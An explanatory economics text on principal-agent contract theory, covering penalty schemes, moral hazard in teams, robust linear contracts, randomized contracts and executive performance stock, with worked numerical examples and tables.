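Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, sketches the proof that the contract approaches the first best. Let $F$ be the chance that revenue falls below the cut-off and $F_a$ the rate at which effort changes that chance. Measured in utility, the penalty times $|F_a|$ must equal the agent's marginal cost of effort. The expected penalty is therefore

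$$C'(a)\,\frac{F}{|F_a|}.$$

As the principal lowers the cut-off, $F$ shrinks faster than $|F_a|$, so the expected penalty goes to zero while the incentive stays the same. The agent needs less and less compensation for the risk.

The next table shows this for the example with $r = \sigma^2 = 1$ and a penalty just large enough to induce the first-best effort. With exponential utility, the cost of the risk is $-\ln(1-F/|F_a|)$. Expected revenue is 1.

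| Cut-off, in standard deviations below expected revenue | Chance of the penalty | Penalty | Cost of the risk | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 5.8 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 13.6 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 8 in $10^{24}$ | 51 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The penalty scheme approaches the first best slowly. The best linear contract gives a surplus of 0.25, and the penalty scheme beats it only when the cut-off is more than four standard deviations below the mean and the penalty is more than nine times expected revenue. Improving the scheme further always requires a lower cut-off and a larger penalty, so there is no best contract. Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic", but it bothered theorists because normally distributed revenue is such a natural assumption.

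The scheme also depends on the extreme lower tail of the distribution, which nobody can check with data. A logistic distribution with the same variance looks much like the normal in ordinary samples. But if the noise is logistic, $F/|F_a|$ never falls below 0.55, so however large the penalty, the cost of the risk is at least 0.80, which is more than the entire first-best surplus.

Equity cannot copy the scheme, because it never pays the agent less than zero. Adding a constant that may be negative doesn't help much, because a share changes his pay by the same amount for every unit of revenue. Most of the risk he bears then comes from ordinary results, which provide little information about his effort.

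### Why huge, rare bonuses fail

The likelihood ratio also rises without limit as revenue rises. So it might seem that the principal could respect limited liability and still come close to the first best by offering a very large bonus for extremely high revenue.

Suppose a risk-neutral agent gets a bonus if revenue exceeds 4, which is three standard deviations above its mean when his effort is 1, the level the principal wants. A bonus of 226 makes his marginal gain equal to his marginal cost at that effort. But he would collect it only 0.13% of the time, so the principal would pay him 0.30 on average, less than the 0.50 that the effort costs him. He would do better to make no effort, and better still to choose an effort of about 6.3, which would earn him the bonus 99% of the time.

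A smaller bonus for revenue above 4 doesn't fix this. If the bonus is below about 15, the agent makes almost no effort. Above that, he jumps to an effort of 4.7 or more, so no such bonus makes him choose an effort near 1.

With a bonus for revenue above a cut-off, each unit of effort brings the agent closer to the cut-off and makes the next unit worth more. The intended effort therefore satisfies the marginal condition but is a local minimum of his payoff. Penalties for low revenue have the opposite effect, because each unit of shirking makes the next unit riskier.

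*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999, written in 1975) shows that the agent's marginal condition may therefore not adequately describe his choice. Stole reports that two of the conditions listed earlier for teams are enough to prevent this with one agent. The one that fails here requires $F$ to be convex in effort at every revenue level. When revenue is effort plus noise, this means the density of the noise must rise throughout. A normal density rises below its mean and falls above it, so the condition holds where Mirrlees put his penalties and fails where the bonus would go.

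### Teams that share all their output

Suppose $n$ risk-neutral agents each have the same effort cost as before, and output is the sum of their efforts, with no noise. In the first best, each agent chooses an effort of 1 and the surplus is $n/2$.

An agent with an equity share $\theta$ chooses an effort of $\theta$, so he chooses 1 only if he has a 100% share, which two agents cannot both have. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no rule achieves the first best if it always divides the whole output among the team, even if it has sharp drops in pay or fines some members to pay others. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in full.

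Suppose two agents should together produce 2. If output is 1.9, one of them may have cut his effort to 0.9, which saved him $0.5-0.405=0.095$. Nobody knows which one, so to deter slacking, each agent's pay must fall by at least 0.095 when output drops to 1.9, or 0.19 in total. But the team shares all its output, so total pay falls by only 0.1, and at least one agent gains by slacking. With $n$ agents and a small shortfall $\varepsilon$, total pay would have to fall by about $n\varepsilon$, but it falls by only $\varepsilon$.

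The proof assumes that agents can reduce their effort slightly and that anyone's slacking could have caused the shortfall. Legros and Matthews, in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, published in 1993, found the exact condition for a partnership to reach the first best. Let $a_i(y)$ be the effort at which agent $i$ alone would bring output to $y$ while the others do what they should. Then for every such $y$ we need

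$$y-\sum_i C_i\big(a_i(y)\big)\;\le\;y^*-\sum_i C_i(a_i^*),$$

where the starred values are first-best ones. In the example with two agents, the left side at $y=1.9$ is $1.9-0.81=1.09$, and the right side is 1, so the condition fails.

The condition holds when efforts must match. Suppose output equals the smaller of the two efforts. The first-best effort is then 0.5 each, with a surplus of 0.25, and at an output of 0.4 the left side of the condition is 0.24. Plain equity can achieve the first best here if the partners own the whole output. An agent with a half share works until his marginal cost is 0.5, which happens at the first-best effort, provided that his colleague does the same. An outside principal would do best to give away only half of the output, and would again earn half of the first-best surplus.

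Partners can also reach the first best when each either works or doesn't. Suppose three agents add 3, 4 and 5 to output if they work, and working costs each of them $c$. If all are supposed to work and output is 9 instead of 12, the first agent must have idled. A contract can then fine him and give the money to the other two, so the first best is attainable for any $c$ up to 3. With equity, each agent needs a share of at least $c$ divided by his contribution. These shares total at most 100% only if $c$ is at most 1.28, so equity reaches the first best only when effort costs little relative to what it produces.

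### An outsider who keeps the money

Holmström's remedy is to stop dividing all the output among the agents. In the two-agent team, the principal can pay each agent 0.6 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. An agent who cuts his effort to 0.9 saves 0.095 and loses 0.6, so both choose effort 1. The principal keeps 0.8, and she can keep almost the whole surplus of 1 by lowering the bonuses towards 0.5. The scheme satisfies limited liability because no payment is negative. Equity cannot provide this incentive, because the value of an agent's share falls only slightly when output falls slightly.

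The scheme has a second equilibrium in which nobody works. An agent who expects his colleague to idle would have to produce 2 alone, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.6. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the scheme can also fail when the agents are risk-averse. He studied a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one randomly chosen agent when output is low. The money stays in the team, but the agents dislike the lottery, so the threat is stronger than a certain loss of the same average amount.

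Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, object that the outside principal can now take hidden actions too. She keeps 0.8 if the team meets its target and 1.9 if it narrowly misses. She could secretly pay one agent 0.7 to slack, which more than makes up for what he would lose, and still keep 1.2. Agents who suspect this have less reason to work. They use this objection to explain why firms rely more on supervision than on such schemes, even though supervision costs money.

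The principal can also reach the first best with linear contracts if the agents can pay fees. Each agent pays her $n-\tfrac12$ in advance and receives an amount equal to the team's entire output, so each chooses an effort of 1 and breaks even. Because the agents are risk-neutral, this works even when output is random. In a team of ten, each would pay 9.5 and she would pay out ten times whatever the team produced. She would lose 9 on every extra unit of output, so she would be much more tempted to sabotage the project than with the bonuses.

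No contract of any form removes that temptation and still gets first-best effort from this team. Holmström's proof requires only that total pay fall by no more than output does, and this holds under any contract where the principal never gains from lower output.

### Fines among partners

Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, doubts that partners would sign part of their output over to an outsider, since real partnerships generally share all of their profit. He shows that partners can come as close as they like to the first best without an outsider by having one partner occasionally choose the wrong effort. Legros and Matthews developed this result.

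Stole gives an example with two partners who can each choose any effort from 0 to 2. Partner 2 always chooses 1. Partner 1 chooses 0 with a small probability $\delta$, 2 with the same probability, and 1 otherwise. If output $x$ is between 1 and 3, partner 1 receives $(x-1)^2/2$ and partner 2 receives the rest. Outside that range, partner 1 receives all the output and partner 2 pays him a fine of $f$.

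Partner 1's pay exactly covers his cost at every effort, so he is willing to randomise. Partner 2 would like to slack, because his colleague's pay falls by more than his own when output drops a little. But if he slacks on an occasion when partner 1 is idle, output falls below 1, which only he could have caused. The fine deters him if

$$f\;\ge\;\frac{1-2\delta+3\delta^2}{2\delta(2-\delta)}.$$

| Chance that partner 1 departs from an effort of 1 | Surplus, out of a first best of 1 | Smallest fine that works |
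|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 25 |
| 0.2% | 0.999 | 250 |

The partners produce about 2 between them, so even the fine in the second row is more than twelve times their output. As in Mirrlees's scheme, the fine grows without limit as the partners approach the first best, because the event that triggers it becomes rarer. Partner 1 also earns nothing on average in this version and has no positive reason to choose the right effort. Equal equity shares would give the two partners a surplus of 0.75 with no fines.

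Better information removes the need for large fines. In *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, Miller (1997) studies a partnership of at least three people in which one partner sees what another does. Before output is known, this monitor reports whether he expects the team to reach its target, and he is rewarded for a correct prediction. If output falls short after a bad report, the partners he watched get nothing, and if it falls short after a good report, the partners he did not watch get nothing. There is always an innocent partner to receive the money, so the partners reach the first best while sharing all the output, and nobody pays a fine.

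*Joint Production in Teams* shows that a team can reach the first best if it has several measures of output. When each agent chooses a single level of effort, two measures are generally enough for a team of three or more, and a team of two needs three. When output is random, partners may still be able to reach the first best. Legros and Matsushima (1991) find that under limited liability this depends on the average amount the partners can lose, not on how much each can lose. In all these schemes, each partner's share varies with the outcome, which fixed shares cannot do.

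### What equity earns as the team grows

Return to the principal who owns a project with $n$ agents, whose expected output is the sum of their efforts. If she can pay only in equity, agent $i$ chooses an effort equal to his share $\theta_i$. Expected output is then the total share she gives away, $\Theta=\sum_i\theta_i$, and her profit is

$$(1-\Theta)\,\Theta.$$

With equity pay, the principal does best to give away half of the output, and she earns 1/4 however many agents there are and however she divides that half. An extra agent doesn't raise her earnings, because any share he gets must come from his colleagues or from her. The first-best surplus is $n/2$ with $n$ agents, so she earns half of it with one agent, 5% with ten and 0.5% with a hundred.

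Giving the agents all the output would not solve the problem. If they share it equally, each chooses an effort of $1/n$ and the total surplus is $1-1/(2n)$, which is below 1 for any number of agents.

How much of this loss comes from the restriction to equity depends on how well output reveals effort. If effort determines output exactly, the principal earns almost $n/2$ with the group bonus and loses nearly all of that with equity. If the project can only succeed or fail, with a chance of success proportional to total effort, equity is the best of all contracts. The principal then earns 1/4 with or without the restriction, and the whole loss comes from hidden effort.

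The model of Dasaratha and colleagues is closer to the second situation. They note that the principal cannot use schemes that catch individual shirkers, because output is random, there is only one measure of team performance and payments cannot be negative. They also note that the principal cannot simply sell the firm, because there are several agents and their liability is limited.

| Route to the first best | What it requires | Unrestricted contract | Equity |
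|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the project | One risk-neutral agent who can pay in advance | First best | First best if a fee accompanies a 100% share; half of the surplus without a fee* |
| Pay a wage for meeting a target | One agent and no noise | First best | Half of the surplus* |
| Penalise very low revenue | A thin lower tail and unlimited penalties | Approaches the first best | Does not approach it; with a constant, a fraction $1/(1+r\sigma^2C'')$ of the surplus* |
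| Pay a team only if it meets its target | No noise, and an outsider who will not sabotage the team | First best | 1/4, against a first best of $n/2$* |
| Fine partners after particular outcomes | No noise and very large fines | Approaches the first best | Below 1 for the whole team, against $n/2$* |
| Share output when efforts must match | No noise, and partners who own all the output | First best | First best |

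\* With the quadratic effort cost and additive output of this section's example.

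## Why do principals use fixed shares and options anyway?

Few employers use the schemes that come close to the first best, but many pay commissions, shares and options. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, calls the popularity of linear contracts a longstanding problem for contract theory, because textbook models usually predict more complicated contracts. Economists have offered three kinds of explanation: the principal may know too little to design a complicated contract, the agent may be able to manipulate one, or such a contract may cost too much to run.

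Explaining why contracts are simple may not explain why they take the form of equity. A fixed bonus for reaching a target is as simple as a share of revenue, and an option needs only one more number than a share. We can test each explanation by asking whether it implies that the best contract is equity, that it is an option, or only that its payments do not fall as revenue rises.

### When the principal does not know what the agent can do

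In the models so far, the principal knows every action the agent could take. In Carroll's model she knows some of them, but the agent may have others, and she cannot put probabilities on what they are. She judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected profit she could earn whatever other actions the agent has. Both sides are risk-neutral, the agent has limited liability, and the lowest possible revenue is zero.

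Suppose the agent gets a third of revenue, and the principal knows of an action that would leave him 400 after his costs. If he chooses a different action, it must pay him at least 400 on average. The principal gets twice what he gets, so she earns at least 800 on average.

More generally, let a known action have expected revenue $E$ and cost $c$. With a share $\alpha$, the agent can count on $\alpha E-c$, and the principal receives $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for each unit he is paid. Her guarantee is therefore

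$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha E-c)=(1-\alpha)\Big(E-\frac{c}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Giving the agent a larger share leaves the principal with less of the revenue but raises the agent's guaranteed payoff. The principal's own guarantee is largest at $\alpha=\sqrt{c/E}$, where it equals $(\sqrt E-\sqrt c)^2$. If she knows several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest guarantee.

In the first worked example, moderate work has $E=4$ and $c=1$, which gives a guarantee of 1. Hard work has $E=6$ and $c=2$, which gives a guarantee of 1.07 with a 58% share for the agent. With that share, the principal would earn 2.54 if the agent had no other actions, compared with 3.5 from the best unrestricted contract.

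### Why no other contract guarantees more

The best unrestricted contract in that example pays a bonus of 3 when revenue is 7, which leaves the agent 0.5 from the known actions. Suppose he also has a free action that yields revenue of 7 slightly more than one time in six and nothing otherwise. He takes it because it pays him slightly more than 0.5, and the principal earns about 0.67 instead of 3.5.

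On a plot of pay against revenue, the straight line from zero to the bonus of 3 at revenue 7 is a 3/7 share. This share pays the same as the bonus at revenues 0 and 7 and more at revenue 1, so the agent can now net 0.71 from the known actions. The principal gets 4/3 of whatever the agent is paid, so her guarantee rises to 0.95.

Carroll's proof does the same for any contract. It finds the worst combination of average revenue and average pay that the agent might choose, and draws a straight line through that point that lies on or above the pay schedule everywhere. A contract that follows this line pays the agent at least as much at every revenue level, so the payoff he can count on is no lower. It also ties the principal's profit to that payoff, so her guarantee cannot fall. If the line pays something at zero revenue, she can drop that constant without affecting his choices, which leaves a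 pure share.

This explanation predicts equity and rules out options. The option on half of all revenue above 1, which matches this bonus, also guarantees the principal only 0.67. The best bonus, 4.10, guarantees her 1.00, still less than 1.07. Carroll proves that equity is the only best contract if every known action except idling can produce every revenue level.

A pure share is still best if the agent must be offered a minimum expected payoff, and the principal does not gain by offering a menu of contracts. It is also still best if she knows a lower limit on the cost of producing any given average revenue. But if that limit also depends on how variable revenue is, the best contract can be quadratic in revenue.

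Linear pay also depends on the agent being risk-neutral. If he is risk-averse, the principal's profit is linear in his utility rather than his pay. For example, if his utility from pay $w$ is $2\sqrt w$ and the contract makes her profit equal to that utility, he earns 1 at revenue 3, 4 at revenue 8 and 9 at revenue 15, so his share rises from 33% to 60%.

### Is the worst case too extreme?

A principal who looks only at the worst case ignores how unlikely it may be. In the worked example, a half share earns her 3 if she knows all the agent's actions and at least 1 if she doesn't. The bonus earns her 3.5 if she knows them all and at least 0.67 if she doesn't. If the two contracts' worst cases were equally likely, she would prefer the half share only if that probability were above 60%.

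Carroll suggests a looser reading, in which people cannot write down or solve their problem exactly and settle for a contract that does reasonably well in many approximate models. He also shows that the result holds even if the principal worries about just one unknown action, though that action could be almost anything. The result would fail if she feared only actions similar to those she knows. He warns economists not to use his result to justify assuming a linear contract in models where the principal knows everything, because the best share is generally different. In the example, she would choose a quarter or a half instead of 58%.

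A principal who cares only about her guarantee can also do better by choosing the agent's share at random. Ashwin Kambhampati showed in 2023 that mixing two linear contracts beats any single contract, which raised the possibility that the best random contract would not be linear at all. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, prove that it is. Any lottery over contracts can be improved by replacing each contract in it with a pure share, so the agent always ends up with equity. Let $U(\alpha)$ be the payoff that the known actions give the agent under a share $\alpha$. The best guarantee is the largest value of

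$$\frac{U(\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the worked example, drawing the share at random guarantees the principal 1.83, compared with 1.07 for a single fixed share. She draws a share between zero and 70%, and half of the draws are below 45%. Randomizing helps because the agent's unknown actions are fixed before the draw, and the action that hurts her most at one share is not the worst at another. It would not help if the worst case could depend on the share she drew.

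Kambhampati and colleagues show that the gain from a lottery can be arbitrarily large, so a principal who maximised her guarantee should often use one. Employers do not seem to set pay this way, which fits Carroll's looser reading better than the literal model.

### Teams

In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) extend the argument to several agents who may have actions unknown to the principal. They show that the contract should align the agents' interests by making their pay rise and fall together in fixed proportion. Otherwise, some unknown action might let one agent gain at a colleague's expense and reduce the team's total output.

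If the team shares all its output, the best contract gives each member a fixed share. If an outside owner keeps part of the output, a linear contract also gives her the best guarantee. The free-rider problem remains, and the owner can guarantee herself a positive profit only if the actions she knows about are productive enough. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, show that she can improve on this guarantee too by randomising.

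Unknown actions may explain why a team holds equity in its own project, but many firms also give ordinary employees shares in the whole company. Dicks and Fulghieri (2024) find this puzzling, because any one employee's work has little effect on the company's results, and the shares expose employees to risks from other divisions. They look for the reason in ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds.

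### When the principal does not know what the agent believes

An agent's effort depends on what he thinks it will achieve, and the principal may not know what he thinks. In Rosenthal (2025), *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, both sides agree on the cost of each level of effort and the average output it produces. But the principal does not know how widely the agent thinks output is spread around that average, and she again looks for the contract with the best guarantee.

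In Rosenthal's examples, low, medium and high effort produce 40, 80 and 120 on average. Low effort costs the agent nothing and high effort costs him 20.

| Cost of medium effort | Highest possible output | Best contract | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 160 | 30% share | 84 |
| 5 | 160 | All output above 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 250 | 37.5% share | 75 |

With a share, only average output matters to the agent, so the principal can predict his choice. In the second row, she would have to give him 37.5% to be sure of high effort, because high effort costs him 15 more than medium effort and adds 40 to output. She would then keep 75. With the option, he may choose medium effort, but by her own estimate she would then pay nothing and keep 80. If he chooses high effort, she pays 40 and also keeps 80.

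The option works only if the agent never prefers low effort. When output cannot exceed 160, the most optimistic agent thinks low effort produces 160 a quarter of the time, which would pay him 20 on average. High effort pays him at least 40 and costs him 20, so he is no worse off choosing it. When output can reach 250, he may think low effort produces 250 16% of the time. He would then expect the option to pay him 27.2 for no work, so he might choose low effort and leave the principal with 40.

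Rosenthal proves that the best contract always has the form $\max(\alpha v+\beta,0)$, where $v$ is output. It is an option if $\beta$ is negative. A linear contract is best if the range of possible outputs is wide, roughly four times the range of averages. So in this model, uncertainty about beliefs can explain both linear contracts and options, and options should be more common in jobs where exceptional results are impossible.

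Options also do well when the principal is unsure about luck. In *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise* (Carroll and Meng, 2016), the agent sees his luck before choosing how hard to work, while the principal knows only its average and lowest possible value. Suppose effort $a$ adds $a$ to revenue and costs the agent $a^2/2$, and luck adds 0.5 on average and never less than zero. The best equity share is 25%, which adds 0.0625 to the profit the principal would make without incentives. An option on half of revenue above 0.25 adds 0.125, twice as much.

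Both contracts give the agent the same incentive at every level of luck, but the option does not pay him for low revenues that he would never produce if he worked as intended. This result requires that luck have no upper limit.

### Agents who adjust their effort over time

A contract that pays for the final result can stop motivating the agent before the period ends. Under Mirrlees's penalty scheme, for example, an agent who is far above the cut-off near the end of the year can stop working. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) models an agent who chooses his effort continuously and watches his results accumulate. He has constant absolute risk aversion, so his past earnings do not change his attitude to further risk. The principal therefore wants to give him the same incentive at every moment, whatever has happened so far.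 A contract that does this pays a constant plus a fixed amount for each unit of the final result.

This contract is linear, but it is generally not equity, because the constant can be negative. The result also depends on the agent's preferences. *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives* (Hemmer, 2017) finds that a different kind of risk aversion makes the pay schedule curve upward. Edmans and Gabaix get similarly simple contracts under weaker assumptions about preferences and noise by assuming that the agent sees each period's noise before he acts. In their model, pay is linear in output if effort costs the agent money, but other preferences can make the percentage change in pay linear instead.

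When the agent has limited liability, equity may not be the best contract even if he can adjust his effort over time. Suppose a risk-neutral salesperson can make one sale worth 1 in each of two months, and a probability $p$ of making it costs him $p^2/2$. If the principal pays him a share of sales, the best share is one half, and she earns 0.50. If she instead pays him 1.25 only for selling in both months, he sells with probability 0.75 in the first month. If he succeeds, he makes the second sale for certain, and if he fails, he stops trying. She earns 0.56, because the chance to earn the bonus in the second month also motivates him in the first.

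### Agents who shift revenue between periods

Suppose a salesperson's customers would buy 90 this quarter and 130 next quarter. If he gets a bonus for each quarter with sales of at least 100, he can earn a second bonus by persuading one customer to buy 10 early. If he instead gets a share of sales above 100 in each quarter, he earns commission on 30 if he leaves the timing alone and on 120 if he books all the sales in one quarter. A fixed share of all sales gives him no reason to shift sales between quarters.

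Ian Larkin (2014) found this kind of behaviour at a software vendor whose commission rates rose with quarterly sales. Salespeople cut prices to close deals in the quarters when commissions paid them most, which cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue.

If the same pay schedule applies every quarter, an agent can gain by moving sales between quarters unless pay is a straight-line function of sales, with or without a salary. The incentive to move sales therefore explains linear contracts and is a reason not to give a salesperson options on quarterly sales. It is a weaker reason not to give options on a company's shares, because moving a sale from one quarter to the next changes the share price only if it misleads investors.

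### Agents who can gamble

An agent may also be able to make revenue riskier without changing its average, for example by taking on a speculative customer. In the three-outcome example with a risk-neutral agent, revenue is 0, 10 or 20. Suppose whenever revenue would have been 10, the agent can secretly swap it for a coin flip between 0 and 20. An option on all revenue above 10 pays him nothing at 10 but an average of 5 from the coin flip, so he makes the swap.

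| Contract | Principal's profit without gambling | Principal's profit with gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 11.67 at revenue 20 | 3.521 | 2.682 |
| Option on all revenue above 10 | 3.500 | 2.938 |
| Equity, 31.5% share | 3.169 | 3.169 |

The gamble makes the agent more likely to be paid for revenue he did not cause. It raises the bonus's price of incentives from $0.167+a$ to $0.278+a$, which is the price under equity. If the principal cuts the bonus to its new optimum, 6.30, she earns 3.169, the same as with equity.

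Daniel Barron, George Georgiadis and Jeroen Swinkels (2020) prove that if the agent can freely add such risk, the principal's best contract gives the agent no reason to do so. For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, that contract is linear. Carroll describes a 1998 model by Peter Diamond in which the agent can choose any spread of results around a given average. A linear contract is again optimal, though other contracts do equally well.

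These results assume that the principal would want pay to rise faster at high revenues if the agent could not gamble. When effort mainly raises the chance of revenue 10 and a capped bonus is best, the agent loses by gambling, so the principal can keep using that bonus.

A risk-averse agent also dislikes gambles, so the principal can let his pay curve upwards to some extent without making him want to gamble. Under the optimal contract for Holmström's repairman, the repairman's utility from money is $x+\tfrac12$, where $x$ is the machine's running time, so he is indifferent to a gamble on $x$ that keeps the same average.

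Sometimes the principal wants the agent to take risks, as in the later calibrations of chief executives' pay. Hidden gambling is therefore a poor explanation for executives' equity, though it is a good one where extra risk brings no benefit.

### Parties who can hide or add revenue

Pay must rise by between zero and one unit for each extra unit of revenue to stop the agent from hiding sales or passing off borrowed money as revenue, as in the earlier examples. The same condition removes the principal's temptation to hold revenue back.

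Equity, options and capped bonuses all satisfy this condition, so hidden revenue alone explains only why pay rises with revenue. Innes needed further assumptions to derive an option contract. His option also gives the agent everything above the threshold, whereas a manager with stock options receives only a small fraction of any gain.

### The cost of running a complicated contract

To set a separate payment for every outcome, the principal has to know how effort changes the probability of each one, while to find the best equity share she only needs to know how effort changes average revenue. With separate payments, she also has to explain the contract to the agent, and the two sides have to agree on which outcome occurred.

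Disputes are more likely when a small difference in revenue changes pay by a lot. In the six-outcome example at the start, the agent would lose his whole payment if recorded revenue were 5.2 instead of 5, so both sides would have a strong interest in how the accountant classified a single sale. With equity, such a sale would change his pay by less than the sale was worth.

An agent who misunderstands a contract may not respond to it as the principal intends. Rosenthal cites evidence that many people respond to complicated price or pay schedules as if they were linear. In a version of his model where the agent makes this mistake, the principal gains nothing by offering anything more complicated than a linear contract.

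Simple contracts also have administrative costs. Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz wrote in 1983 that changing a piece rate is "costly and contentious". The tree-planting firms in British Columbia, for example, have to set a different rate for each type of terrain. A share of revenue adjusts automatically when prices change, but not when the work becomes harder.

Measurement can also be so difficult that the best contract has no incentive pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) discusses a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is. If she pays for speed, he neglects care, so a fixed price is best even if he does not mind risk. Holmstrom applies the same lesson to Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

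The same model explains why fast-food chains use strong incentives for some restaurants and none for others. A franchisee pays royalties of at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while managers of similar restaurants that the chain owns typically get no explicit incentive pay. Strong incentives to sell today do not make the franchisee neglect the long-term value of the business, because he owns it. A hired manager does not, so the chain avoids rewarding him for short-term sales alone.

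Equity in a whole business reduces this problem because it rewards careful work that nobody measures, if that work eventually raises the value of the business. But Holmstrom and Milgrom assume linear pay in this model, so the model explains how strong incentives should be but not why they take the form of a share.

Administrative costs explain why contracts have few terms, but not which terms they have. A target bonus has only two, the target and the amount, and costs little to administer when both sides agree on how to measure the result. Administrative costs could therefore justify the copper mine's bonus, but they would not by themselves make equity the best simple scheme.

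### Executive stock that depends on targets

Large companies have been moving away from the simplest contracts for their top executives, and much of the stock they award now depends on performance targets. In a typical plan, an executive has a target of 100 shares and receives between 0 and 200 three years later, depending on profits or on how the company's stock return compares with its rivals'. If the share price rises 20%, from $50 to $60, and he gets the maximum, his award is worth $12,000, which is 2.4 times the $5,000 that the 100 target shares were worth at the original price.

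Carr Bettis, John Bizjak, Jeffrey Coles and Swaminathan Kalpathy (2018) found that the fraction of large American companies using awards with such conditions rose from 20% in 1998 to 70% in 2012. Surveys by pay consultants put it above 90% among the very largest by the early 2020s. The companies using complicated contracts are those with the most at stake and with staff and consultants to design the plans, which is evidence that administrative costs matter.

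Targets let a company use information that its own share price does not provide. If every firm in an industry does well, luck probably explains much of an executive's success, and Holmström's principle that any informative signal is valuable suggests taking that into account. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström cautions that completely protecting an oil company's executives from changes in the oil price would distort their investment decisions, and that comparing people who work together discourages them from helping each other.

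Critics think that the plans are too complicated and that boards cannot choose good targets three years ahead. Thresholds also bring back the temptation to shift profits between periods. These critics would replace the plans with ordinary shares that the executive must hold for many years. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has favoured this since 2017, and the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of American pension funds and other large shareholders, made a similar recommendation in 2019.

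The proxy adviser ISS, which recommends to shareholders how to vote, long regarded heavy reliance on stock without performance targets as a weakness. In late 2025 it changed its guidelines for 2026 to treat such stock more favourably if executives have to wait long enough for it.

Holmström thinks companies were wrong to let executives sell their options so quickly in the 1990s, and that vesting periods, the time before an executive owns an award outright, may still be too short. He considers longer periods unlikely to distort a chief executive's decisions, because they let pay reflect information that arrives late. But long-held stock still rewards executives when the whole market rises, which comparing their performance with rivals' is supposed to prevent.
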